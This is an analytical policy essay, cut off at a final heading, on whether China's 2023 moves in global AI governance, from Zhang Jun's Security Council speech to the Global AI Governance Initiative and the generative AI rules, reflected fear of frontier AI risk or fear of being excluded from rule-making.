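# China's policymakers, frontier AI risk and the fear of exclusion from global AI governance in 2023

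## Background: China, frontier AI and the new governance forums of 2023

In 2023 China's government entered the international debate about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October. A few weeks later a Chinese vice minister attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where China signed a declaration on those dangers along with the United States, the European Union and others. Chinese officials also voiced concern that other states might exclude China from the bodies that would govern AI. China's policymakers may therefore have acted either because they had come to fear the technology or because they feared that others would write the rules without them.

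### Frontier AI and its dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of a given time, so the set of systems it covers keeps changing. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, applies the term to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" and to specialised systems capable of comparable harm. Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and foreign specialists in AI safety, gives examples in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It counts GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as frontier models, but not the older GPT-3. Newer systems have long since overtaken all three. The report also excludes AlphaGo, which plays only one board game, but a specialised model for bioengineering can qualify.

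Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse. This could happen through misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon, or through loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Definitions of loss of control still vary, and even the International AI Safety Report and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models differ on which outcomes count. Scientists disagree about how likely these harms are and how soon they might happen, as Matt Sheehan points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). Some policy specialists regard the subject as a distraction from harm that AI already does. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, and much of what outsiders know about the Chinese debate comes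 from this work.

### The word *anquan*

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026) distinguishes the two meanings in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this *anquan* is not that *anquan*"), a paper for Chinese engineers. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. A car has a safety problem if it misjudges the road because its perception system has limits, and a security problem if a hacker takes it over. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a shift of mission, but both nouns are usually translated into Chinese as *anquan*. Zhao wants engineers to use a separate word, *anbao* (安保), for security. The proposal dates from May 2026, so it does not help in interpreting documents from 2023.

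Sheehan said in an interview with Colville (2024), *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that when the Party spoke of *anquan* in connection with AI, it had mostly meant ideological security, political stability and content security. Content security means keeping AI output within the state's rules on political and other speech. A chatbot that criticises the Party breaches content security even if nobody has attacked the chatbot and nobody is harmed.

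English translations of Chinese AI documents differ on whether to use "safety" or "security". *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), from the Standardization Administration of China, is a draft national standard for generative AI services, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or video for the public. Its Chinese drafters used "basic security requirements" in their own English title. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote "basic safety requirements" instead, because they judged that the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. But in its summary, the centre describes the standard's main purpose as stopping AI systems from generating content that the Party finds objectionable, and the first group of risks in the appendix includes incitement to subvert state power. Neither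 English word would lead a newcomer to expect these political controls. In an earlier Chinese document, the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), the centre's translator used "security" nearly throughout.

Translating *anquan* as either "safety" or "security" can mislead. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against reading agreement with Western fears into Chinese texts merely because "AI safety" appears in the translation. Always writing "security" would hide such agreement where it exists. Chinese leaders have long called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan judged from the context that they were thinking of national security and of China's sovereign control over the technology, although "controllable" looks like a reference to loss of control. Sheehan and Concordia AI both write "safety/security"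 where the context does not settle the sense.

### Who makes Chinese AI policy

Xi Jinping sets the direction of AI policy but does not appear to have managed the details, at least up to mid-2023. Sheehan (2023) reached that view in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, partly because state media had not credited Xi with directing the AI rules, though they often credit him in other fields, and partly because many provisions could be traced to think tanks and academics. Below the top leadership, ministries compete for influence.

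The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator whose main job is controlling online content, led the first wave of AI rules. It wrote the drafts, often with experts from institutes attached to other ministries, and then brought those ministries in as co-signatories. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research, and its expert committee issued ethical principles for AI in 2019 and 2021. The vice minister who went to Bletchley came from this ministry. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and it supervises an influential think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, is another rival to the Cyberspace Administration. It signed the generative AI rules of July 2023 second, ahead of five other bodies,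 and in China the order of signatures roughly reflects rank.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks for China abroad. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes the ministry as able to frame principles but lacking the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the agencies that run domestic AI policy. The ministry relies on outside experts, notably at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The institute's dean, Xue Lan, is an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Its honorary dean, Fu Ying, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

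Such academics matter more in China than in the United States, where technology executives dominate the debate. They sit on the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them on draft rules. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, is perhaps the most respected scientist among them. Gao Wen of Peking University led the Politburo's first study session devoted to AI, in 2018. It is hard to establish how much of what these academics believe reaches the leadership. When Colville asked what the Party's top figures understand about AI, Sheehan replied, "we don't really know", and turned instead to whom they listen to.

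This division of labour limits what any one document can prove. A rule from the Cyberspace Administration may contain nothing about catastrophe because catastrophe is not the agency's job. Likewise, a foreign ministry speech about human control over AI may not reflect the priorities of the planners and security officials who would have to act on it.

### ChatGPT and the chip controls

Before late 2022, many people in the Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI and had perhaps passed it in some areas. According to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy (2025), they believed this because Chinese firms dominated the world market in facial recognition and China published more AI research than any other country. Regulators felt able to be strict, and on 25 November 2022 they completed rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and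 other synthetic media.

Five days later the US company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sheehan said at a Washington event that it "shattered" the belief that China was level or ahead (The Washington Times, 2024). In July 2023 a speaker on a panel at Brookings, another US think tank, said the conventional view was that China was at least two to three years behind (Brookings, 2023). The release also came at a bad time for China's economy, which had grown by only 3.1 per cent in 2022. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. Leaders now wanted AI companies to grow quickly and were ready to give up some control to achieve this.

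The other blow came on 7 October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Training large AI models takes many of these chips, which are mostly US-designed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the measures. Exporters needed licences for certain high-performance chips and for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. The department also restricted chipmaking equipment and would by default refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Officials justified the controls by citing China's military use of computing and its surveillance of its own citizens.

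The controls had a modest immediate effect, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and the US chipmaker Nvidia designed new ones that stayed within the limits, but in late 2022 they looked like a threat to the survival of Chinese AI development. Washington then moved to close the gaps. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), dated 17 October, announced a limit on "performance density" to block redesigned chips and a licence requirement for sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The announcement came two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and the new chip rule took effect two weeks after it.

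These events pushed Chinese policymakers in more than one direction. ChatGPT showed how fast the technology was moving, and Chinese scientists talked far more about its dangers afterwards. It also showed that the United States was ahead and might therefore expect to write the rules. The chip controls gave Beijing a fresh example of Washington using its lead to shut China out. Yet a country that is behind also has reasons to play down danger and hurry, and Chinese policy advisers often quoted a Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Because ChatGPT increased both the fear of AI and the fear of exclusion, China's greater activity abroad after its release cannot alone show which fear drove it.

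### Why governments started new forums

Rapid progress in AI left governments looking for ways to manage a technology that a few countries build and that crosses borders easily. In spring 2023 OpenAI's founders proposed an international body for the most powerful systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the idea, but no such agency emerged. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that several overlapping forums were more likely because the problems were too varied for one institution and treaties take years to negotiate. Organisers then had to choose whom to admit. A UN body includes every state but moves slowly, whereas a small group of like-minded states can act faster and settle for non-binding principles. The G7, a club of rich democracies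 to which China does not belong, took the second approach in its Hiroshima process. Each new selective forum gave Beijing reason to worry about exclusion, whatever it thought of the risks under discussion.

### Two readings and a test

China may have engaged abroad because its policymakers feared dangerous AI (the concern reading) or because they feared that others would write the rules without China (the exclusion reading). Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expressed the exclusion reading at the event that The Washington Times covered, naming exclusion from global policy discussions as one of the biggest AI risks facing the country.

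Fear of dangerous AI and fear of exclusion could both have contributed to what China did. A minister who believes that AI could kill large numbers of people has more reason to want a say in the rules. But the two fears may not fully explain China's actions, since a government may also join talks for prestige, for trade or to please developing countries. It is therefore more useful to ask separately whether each fear contributed.

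A piece of evidence helps with either question only if it would be likelier under one answer than under the other. For the concern reading, the rule of probability known as Bayes' theorem puts this as

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if concern mattered ÷ probability of the evidence if it did not).

Some invented numbers show how a government's actions can be evidence of its motives. Suppose that a government worried about catastrophe would sign a non-binding declaration nine times in ten, and that a government worried only about being excluded from AI governance would sign just as often. The ratio of the two probabilities is one, so a signature doesn't change the odds that the government is worried about catastrophe. Now suppose that the first government would force its own companies to run expensive tests for dangerous capabilities six times in ten,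 and the second only twice in ten. The ratio is three, so requiring the tests would change even odds to three to one.

Sheehan reasons the same way about Bletchley, without the arithmetic. The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and China had other reasons to attend, so its signature could have reflected real concern or "simply geopolitical maneuvering". Better evidence of concern would be actions that required China to give something up, were aimed at a domestic audience, or predated the forums it wished to join. The best evidence that China feared exclusion would be conduct that responded to who was included rather than to the dangers of AI, such as objecting to a forum's guest list or proposing a rival body in which China was sure of a seat.

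### Timeline of 2023

The two May dates come from a chronology in The Republic of Agora (2024).

- **11 April:** The Cyberspace Administration publishes strict draft rules for generative AI.
- **19 May:** G7 leaders discuss AI governance at their summit in Hiroshima.
- **30 May:** The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, publishes a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, with leading scientists and company heads among the signatories.
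- **June:** The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, holds a day-long forum on frontier AI safety with Chinese and Western scientists.
- **July:** Chinese regulators issue the final, softer generative AI rules, which take effect in August.
- **17 October:** The United States tightens its chip export controls.
- **October:** Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum; the G7 releases its Hiroshima principles soon afterwards.
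- **1–2 November:** Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and China signs the declaration.
- **December:** The UN's advisory body on AI publishes its interim report.

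## What Chinese leaders and diplomats said

Four official texts contain the main statements by China's leaders and diplomats about AI risk in 2023. Two are summaries, published by state media for readers at home, of closed Party meetings. The other two are a speech to the United Nations Security Council and a set of proposals that Xi announced, both addressed to foreign governments. Complaints about exclusive groups and references to keeping AI under human control appear only in the texts for foreign governments.

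### Two Party meetings in spring

On 28 April the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials, met under Xi to review the economy. The readout (the official summary) has one sentence on AI. In Xinhua's English version, *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), the Politburo called for attention to "the development of artificial general intelligence" and for "remaining on high alert against risks". According to Heide's analysis for the research group GovAI, *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, no earlier Politburo readout had promoted general AI.

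The warning sounds stronger in English than in the original Chinese, which has only 重视防范风险, "attach importance to preventing risks", and uses the same verb for developing the technology. It is also unclear which technology the drafters meant. Heide points out that translators sometimes render 通用人工智能 as "artificial general intelligence", which suggests a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, and sometimes as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could mean systems like ChatGPT. The *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper that explains the Party's economic policies, defined the term as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", but this doesn't settle which meaning the drafters intended.

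The Politburo seems to have been thinking mainly about growth, because the sentence comes at the end of a paragraph on modernising industry, just after remarks on electric vehicles, charging stations and power grids. A later paragraph on risks that officials must "prevent and defuse" covers small banks, the housing market and local government debt, but doesn't mention AI. Within weeks, the Beijing city government, which led the way in carrying out the new policy, issued two plans, mostly about computing power, training data and better algorithms. But the city also wanted independent bodies to develop tests for large models, and more research on aligning AI with human intentions, a recognised branch of AI safety.

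The Politburo may have been thinking mainly of risks from the content that generative AI produces. The regulation scholar You Chuanman, quoted in the South China Morning Post article *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, thought that this content was "in essence" the difficulty for regulators. The timing is consistent with this reading, since the internet regulator had published its strict draft rules on chatbots less than three weeks earlier.

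On 30 May Xi chaired a meeting of the Party's National Security Commission, its first under the Central Committee that took office in 2022. Xi heads the commission, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), and Xinhua's Chinese readout lists three other members of the Politburo's Standing Committee as attending as his deputies. The passage on AI was again short. The Associated Press, in *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023), quoted it as a call to "safeguard political security" and to "improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". Political security means, above all, the Party's hold on power. Heide gave what seems to be the same phrase as "a raised level of AI safety governance", which someone who saw only that version could take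 for a statement about dangerous AI systems.

The commission also told officials to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios". In the Chinese text, this remark concerns national security as a whole, not AI in particular. The commission is very unlikely to have been responding to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which was published the same day and which the Associated Press reported together with the meeting. The commission met in the afternoon, Beijing time, when it was still night in the United States.

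### Zhang Jun at the Security Council

China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, addressed the Security Council and Secretary-General Guterres at a meeting on AI and international peace on 18 July. An ambassador ranks far below the Politburo and presents the foreign ministry's line, but Zhang could say much more than appeared in the readouts. His speech, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), is the fullest official Chinese statement of the year on both the dangers of AI and exclusion from its governance.

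He began with the familiar harms of lost privacy, false information, inequality and disrupted employment. The only problem he called a "significant threat to international peace and security" was misuse, especially by terrorists or extremists. He then set out five principles.

Zhang's first principle was "ethics first". He said that AI's effects "may exceed human cognitive boundaries" and that rules should stop AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse". He immediately added that each country should be free to govern AI according to its own national conditions.

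Under "safety and controllability", he said countries should "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur" and should test AI systems throughout their life cycle, so that mankind has "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". He also asked leading technology companies to avoid developing or using technologies that could have serious negative consequences.

Zhang's remark about the stop button was probably about AI systems of all kinds, not only weapons. It came in a sentence about testing AI in general, and the next sentence was about technology companies. He was addressing the Security Council and had just said that "autonomous machine killing" must not occur, but he discussed military AI separately, under a later principle on peaceful use. The Chinese scientist Zeng Yi had warned the same meeting of human extinction. Zhang thanked him for the briefing but did not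 repeat the warning.

In his remarks on "fairness and inclusiveness", Zhang accused "a certain developed country", plainly the United States, of seeking "to build exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony. He then opposed "various forms of exclusive clubs, decoupling and disconnection" in his remarks on "openness".

Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, reads Zhang's mention of small clubs as a reference to US chip controls. The wording supports this, because Zhang went straight on to accuse the same country of obstructing others' technological development and putting up technological barriers. On this reading, his main complaint was about access to technology rather than exclusion from meetings where others write rules. He also raised rule-making, but more mildly and on behalf of others, saying that developing countries should have more "representation,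 voice, and rights of decision-making" and that the UN should coordinate.

The angriest line in Zhang's speech is therefore weaker evidence of a fear of exclusion from AI governance than it seems, because it shows resentment at losing access to technology. Zhang did not connect the two, though that resentment could easily turn into suspicion of any US-led forum, since governments that agree to deny China chips might also agree on AI rules without it.

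Both complaints predated the new forums. In November 2022, a month after the first big round of chip controls, the foreign ministry submitted a paper on AI ethics in Geneva. Most of it concerned privacy, fairness and rights, in language Huang finds hard to tell from an American organisation's. But the ministry also denounced the "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development", in almost the same terms Zhang used eight months later.

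China's wish for a more inclusive body also predates the G7's Hiroshima summit. In February 2023, the Chinese government's *Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023) proposed "an international mechanism with broad participation" to govern AI. The proposal was fifteenth in a list of twenty items, between biosecurity and outer space. In the same list, China asked for global digital rules that take every country's wishes and interests into account. China makes similar requests on many subjects, so this one alone can't show that exclusion from AI governance had become a particular fear in 2023.

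### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of governments that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Unlike an ambassador's speech, it had the backing of China's top leader. In the covering note to *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) asked Guterres to circulate the initiative as a General Assembly document. The UN issued it on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened.

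The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has a short preamble and eleven proposals. The ministry warns of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" in the preamble, and in the third proposal it calls on countries to fight the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.

The clause on human control is in the fifth proposal, which begins with a system for testing AI according to its level of risk. Under the proposal, organisations that develop AI should make it more explainable and predictable, "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. This is less vivid than a stop button, but it more clearly makes developers responsible for improving the software itself.

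Under the fourth proposal, all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. As in Zhang's speech, China objects to these groups because they hold back other countries' technology.

Other passages concern who writes the rules. The ninth proposal calls for "wide participation and consensus-based decision-making". The last calls for a stronger voice for developing countries and supports talks "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution for AI. These passages are better evidence for the exclusion reading than the line about exclusive groups, because they concern who takes part and how decisions are made. They are also longer than the clause on human control.

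Part of the Initiative is meant to protect the Chinese state from foreign AI. The second proposal is that suppliers of AI products should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in a country's "social systems and social order". Huang connects this with Chinese policymakers' worries after ChatGPT appeared. A government could want such protection without having thought about the risk of losing control of AI.

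Huang also noticed that the English text uses "security" where earlier statements used "safety". Zhang spoke of "safety and controllability" in July, while the Initiative's preamble calls for AI that is "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". Huang suggested that Beijing might be moving towards more practical concerns, but acknowledges that both English words translate *anquan*. A different translator could therefore account for the whole change.

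The Initiative came one day after Washington tightened its chip controls and two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Its closeness to the chip controls is probably a coincidence, because governments set the dates of international forums well in advance and the complaint about obstruction was already eleven months old. Its closeness to Bletchley is less likely to be one. The Belt and Road Forum would have taken place anyway, but Beijing chose to announce a text on AI there, and Britain had announced its summit in June. The G7 was also about to resume its Hiroshima talks. In August Xi had already proposed an AI study group within BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies that includes China. Huang thinks the timing helped China set the tone.

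Beijing seems to have wanted to publish its own principles before other governments published theirs. This somewhat supports the view that it feared exclusion, though a government alarmed by AI might also want to speak before a summit on the subject. But such a government would have less reason to spend so much of the text on equal rights and the UN.

| Date in 2023 | Who spoke | Audience | On danger | On exclusion |
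|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April | Politburo, chaired by Xi | Officials and the public in China | "high alert against risks" | Nothing |
| 30 May | National Security Commission, chaired by Xi | Officials and the public in China | Better "security governance" of data and AI | Nothing |
| 18 July | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN | Security Council | "runaway wild horse"; "stop button" | "exclusive small clubs" |
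| 18 October | Xi, with a text from the foreign ministry | Belt and Road governments, then all UN members | AI "always remains under human control" | "exclusive groups"; "unilateral coercive measures" |

If the leadership had feared loss of control in 2023, one might expect some sign of it in what the Party told its own officials, but the two readouts contain none. Diplomats who wanted a welcome at Western forums had good reason to use the language of those forums. This difference between audiences makes it harder to conclude that the leadership was concerned. However, the readouts are brief summaries of secret discussions, and nobody outside knows what the commission heard about AI on 30 May. The lack of any mention of exclusion is even weaker evidence of what leaders thought, because governments naturally address complaints about each other to foreign audiences.

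### Where "human control" came from

The phrase about human control came from domestic policy. In September 2021 the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance issued its "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence". One of the six norms was to "ensure that AI is always under human control", which Sheehan regards as the first hint that worries about frontier AI had entered Chinese policy. The norms were soft law from a single ministry and carried no penalties. Two years later nearly the same words appeared in the Initiative, backed by Xi's authority.

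The committee wrote its norm more than a year before ChatGPT and the chip controls, and well before any government proposed the forums of 2023, so it can't have been an attempt to be included in them. The norm is good evidence that some Chinese experts took the problem seriously early on.

Sheehan describes the Initiative as making human control a principle that the top leadership endorsed. That is true of the text, but the clause may not reflect Xi's own thinking. The foreign ministry relies on outside experts such as those at Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua, and Xue chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 norms. A ministry official drafting principles for Xi to announce could have taken the clause from those norms. It would then be evidence of what Xue's committee thought in 2021, but very little evidence of what Xi thought in 2023. Beijing has not published a drafting history that would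 settle the question.

Another objection concerns the word "control". If "human control" is just another version of "controllable", an old term in Chinese technology policy, the Initiative contains nothing new. Leaders who applied "controllable" to AI seem to have meant China's own control over the technology. In the Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), two specialists on Chinese technology devoted a segment to the term's many meanings. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic products among them.

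But the Initiative uses both "controllable" and "under human control", and the phrases differ. "Controllable" is one of the usual adjectives in the preamble and could mean any of the things on Arcesati's list. "Under human control" appears in the instructions to developers, next to explainability and predictability. Making a model more predictable would do little to protect China from foreign suppliers, so the phrase probably refers to people's control over the AI system itself.

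A later Party text shows that Chinese drafters can distinguish between the meanings of "controllable". Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the official summary of an April 2025 study session on AI. For Xi's remarks on chips and basic software, it uses 自主可控, "autonomously controllable", meaning that China can make and run them without foreigners. It mentions the "safety, reliability, and controllability" of AI several paragraphs later, together with early warning and emergency response. This is evidence of usage in 2025, so it only makes it more plausible that drafters made the same distinction in 2023.

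The objection still holds against "controllable" on its own, but not against the clause on human control. "Human control" also has no single meaning. According to Arcesati, an essay in the Party's main theory journal in July 2026 extended it to cover the preservation of human judgement and power in an age of AI. Western researchers who worry about loss of control usually mean something narrower and more violent.

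### What they said later

Chinese officials kept speaking of AI's dangers after the Bletchley summit, though they could have stopped if their only aim had been a place at it. Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, called human control over AI a red line at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In July 2025 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that humanity should always control AI, as Concordia AI reported in *Special Edition*. Both audiences were international, as at Bletchley, so the repetition shows only that this language had become standard.

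The decision of the Third Plenum, in July 2024, is better evidence. The Third Plenum is a meeting of the Party's Central Committee that sets economic and social policy roughly every five years, and its decisions are instructions to Chinese officials. In this one, the Party told them to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan concluded from the surrounding text that the Party had large-scale threats to the public in mind, not censorship. The clause is in a subsection on public security, after disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and immediately after cybersecurity, while AI-generated content comes up elsewhere in the document.

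Official study materials on the decision, which Xi helped to edit, also class AI safety with biological security and natural disasters. They call for preventing the risks in advance and keeping them as small as possible, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. An official explainer named jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations" as the risks and did not mention catastrophe, so *The Economist* went too far in calling the decision Xi's "clearest signal yet" that he took the fears of AI "doomers" seriously. A *People's Daily* article did discuss the safety of large general-purpose models. Sheehan judged the signals mixed, which seems right. But a clause deep in a domestic planning document doesn't win China a place in global AI governance, so it's much more likely than a speech in New York to reflect some real worry.

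The Politburo returned to AI risk twice in 2025. Its February study session on public safety covered AI risks alongside disaster prevention and food safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. At the April session on AI itself, the first since 2018, Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. These remarks take up one paragraph of the Xinhua summary, which is mostly about chips, data, talent and how to "win superiority". The summary contains no complaint about exclusive groups, though Xi wanted China to "firmly grasp the initiative" in AI governance as well as in development.

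Xi's language on AI became sharper in the summer of 2026. On 8 July he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described the change in tone as a move from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Nine days later he attended the Shanghai conference in person for the first time. The official account, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), lists the foreign heads of state and government in the audience.

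In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) repeated that AI must be "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). He also went further than any of the 2023 texts by calling on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (失控). Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when Xi used that term about AI specifically, though he had applied it to future technologies in general at a Politburo session that January. Xi also used a more positive version of Zhang's horse metaphor, saying China would make sure that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability".

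The grievance had lasted just as long. In the same paragraph as his remarks on human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. The Associated Press report by Ng and Chan (2026), *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, opened with that objection to US policy. By then China had its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, where its seat was secure. So a wish to be included in global AI governance can hardly explain why Xi talked about loss of control in 2026.

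Fear of exclusion may still explain China's position in 2023. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina, argues that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as distant and low-priority as long as Chinese models lagged behind. In Lu's account, they took it up as those models approached the frontier, partly because a country that wants to lead has to address what worries others. If that's correct, the leaders' concern grew with China's capabilities, and Xi's views in 2026 don't show what he thought in 2023. The later texts fit Lu's account rather well. The official language went from one clause for foreigners in 2023 to an instruction for Chinese officials in 2024 and a warning from Xi himself in 2026.

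### From words to beliefs

Selective quotation can easily make these texts look more single-minded than they are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, collected Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) as proof that China wants to cooperate. The memo quotes Zhang's remarks about a wild horse and a stop button but leaves out his remark about exclusive small clubs. It quotes the call for human control from Xi's Shanghai speech but omits the next sentence, which is about national security. Someone arguing that Beijing cares only about US chip policy could pick the opposite passages from the same texts.

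Even the full text of a statement is not reliable evidence of Chinese policy, because Chinese diplomats have endorsed principles that their government does not follow. In 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration on AI that called for an end to mass surveillance. Huang says the pledge would have banned China's own practices. A commitment to human control was even easier to make, since in 2023 nobody in Beijing had to give up anything to keep it.

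The texts show that by October 2023 the idea of AI beyond human control had reached the people who write for Xi, and that nobody with the power to remove it had done so. The leadership knew of the danger and was willing to put its name to a warning. Published speeches could not show how likely the leaders thought the danger was, or how much growth they would have given up to avoid it. Even after the Shanghai speech, Arcesati found it unclear whether they worry the way safety researchers do about AI pursuing its own goals.

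Official phrases can have effects whether or not the speaker believes them. Samm Sacks, who attended the 2026 conference, said officials there used "careful language on stage" that companies would interpret as guidance. Regulators and companies can thus end up having to act on a phrase that began as diplomacy. In September 2026, for example, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk.

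AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* proposes watching whether Chinese developers keep the safety promises they have signed, which is a stricter test than words. When the article appeared, companies worldwide had a patchy record on the promises made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled theirs.

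## What China's domestic rules covered

Rules show a government's worries better than speeches do, because companies have to pay for tests and sometimes delay products to comply with them. China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, and Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in China #1*, judged that the Cyberspace Administration had moved faster than its US and EU counterparts. But the regulators were mostly worried about what a chatbot might tell the Chinese public.

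### From the April draft to the July measures

The draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration published on 11 April required everything a model generated to be "true and accurate", in the English version by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Translation*. Providers also had to ensure that their training data was accurate. No company could have met that standard, because a language model predicts likely words, which sometimes form false statements, and developers train it on far more internet text than they could check.

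Regulators gave way within three months. Under the final text, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers need only take "effective measures" to make output more accurate and reliable. The ministries also reduced other duties and added support for the industry.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
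| Scope | Services for the public, and possibly research and development | Services for the public only |
| Banned content | Retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to regulators; no deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment | Before any public launch | Only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
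| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | None beyond those in other laws |
| Help for industry | General support for home-grown technology | Support for chips, computing power and shared training data |
| International rules | Not mentioned | China to take part in writing them |

In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng think much of the softening came from comments by companies such as Baidu and SenseTime, and by research institutes with ties to the industry ministry. The list of signatories also grew to include the state's economic planners and the science ministry, neither of which had signed the two previous major AI regulations. The ministries now promised "equal emphasis on development and security" and a "tolerant and cautious" approach.

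For frontier AI, the change in scope matters most. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, told clients that this "greatly reduces the compliance burden at the model development stage". The change was probably smaller than the English translation of the draft suggests. The translation seems to cover research and development in their own right, but the Chinese sentence can also mean development that leads to a public service. Either way, from August a laboratory could train the most capable model in the country and use it internally without any assessment under these rules. The exemption makes sense in a rule about online speech, since the public never sees what an unreleased model writes, but it would be a strange gap in a rule about loss of control, because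 people could lose control of a system before its release.

One addition to the final version is consistent with a fear of exclusion. Under Article 6, China is to "participate in the formulation of international rules related to generative AI", whereas the April draft mentioned international cooperation only on basic technologies. The G7 leaders discussed AI in Hiroshima between the two versions, and the drafters may have been responding to them, though they would have had little time. Sun and Zeng report that the Cyberspace Administration approved the final version internally on 23 May, four days after that discussion and before Britain announced its summit. The addition put the wish to help write international rules into a regulation for Chinese companies, but it takes up only half a sentence in an article mostly about chips and data.

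### What companies had to test

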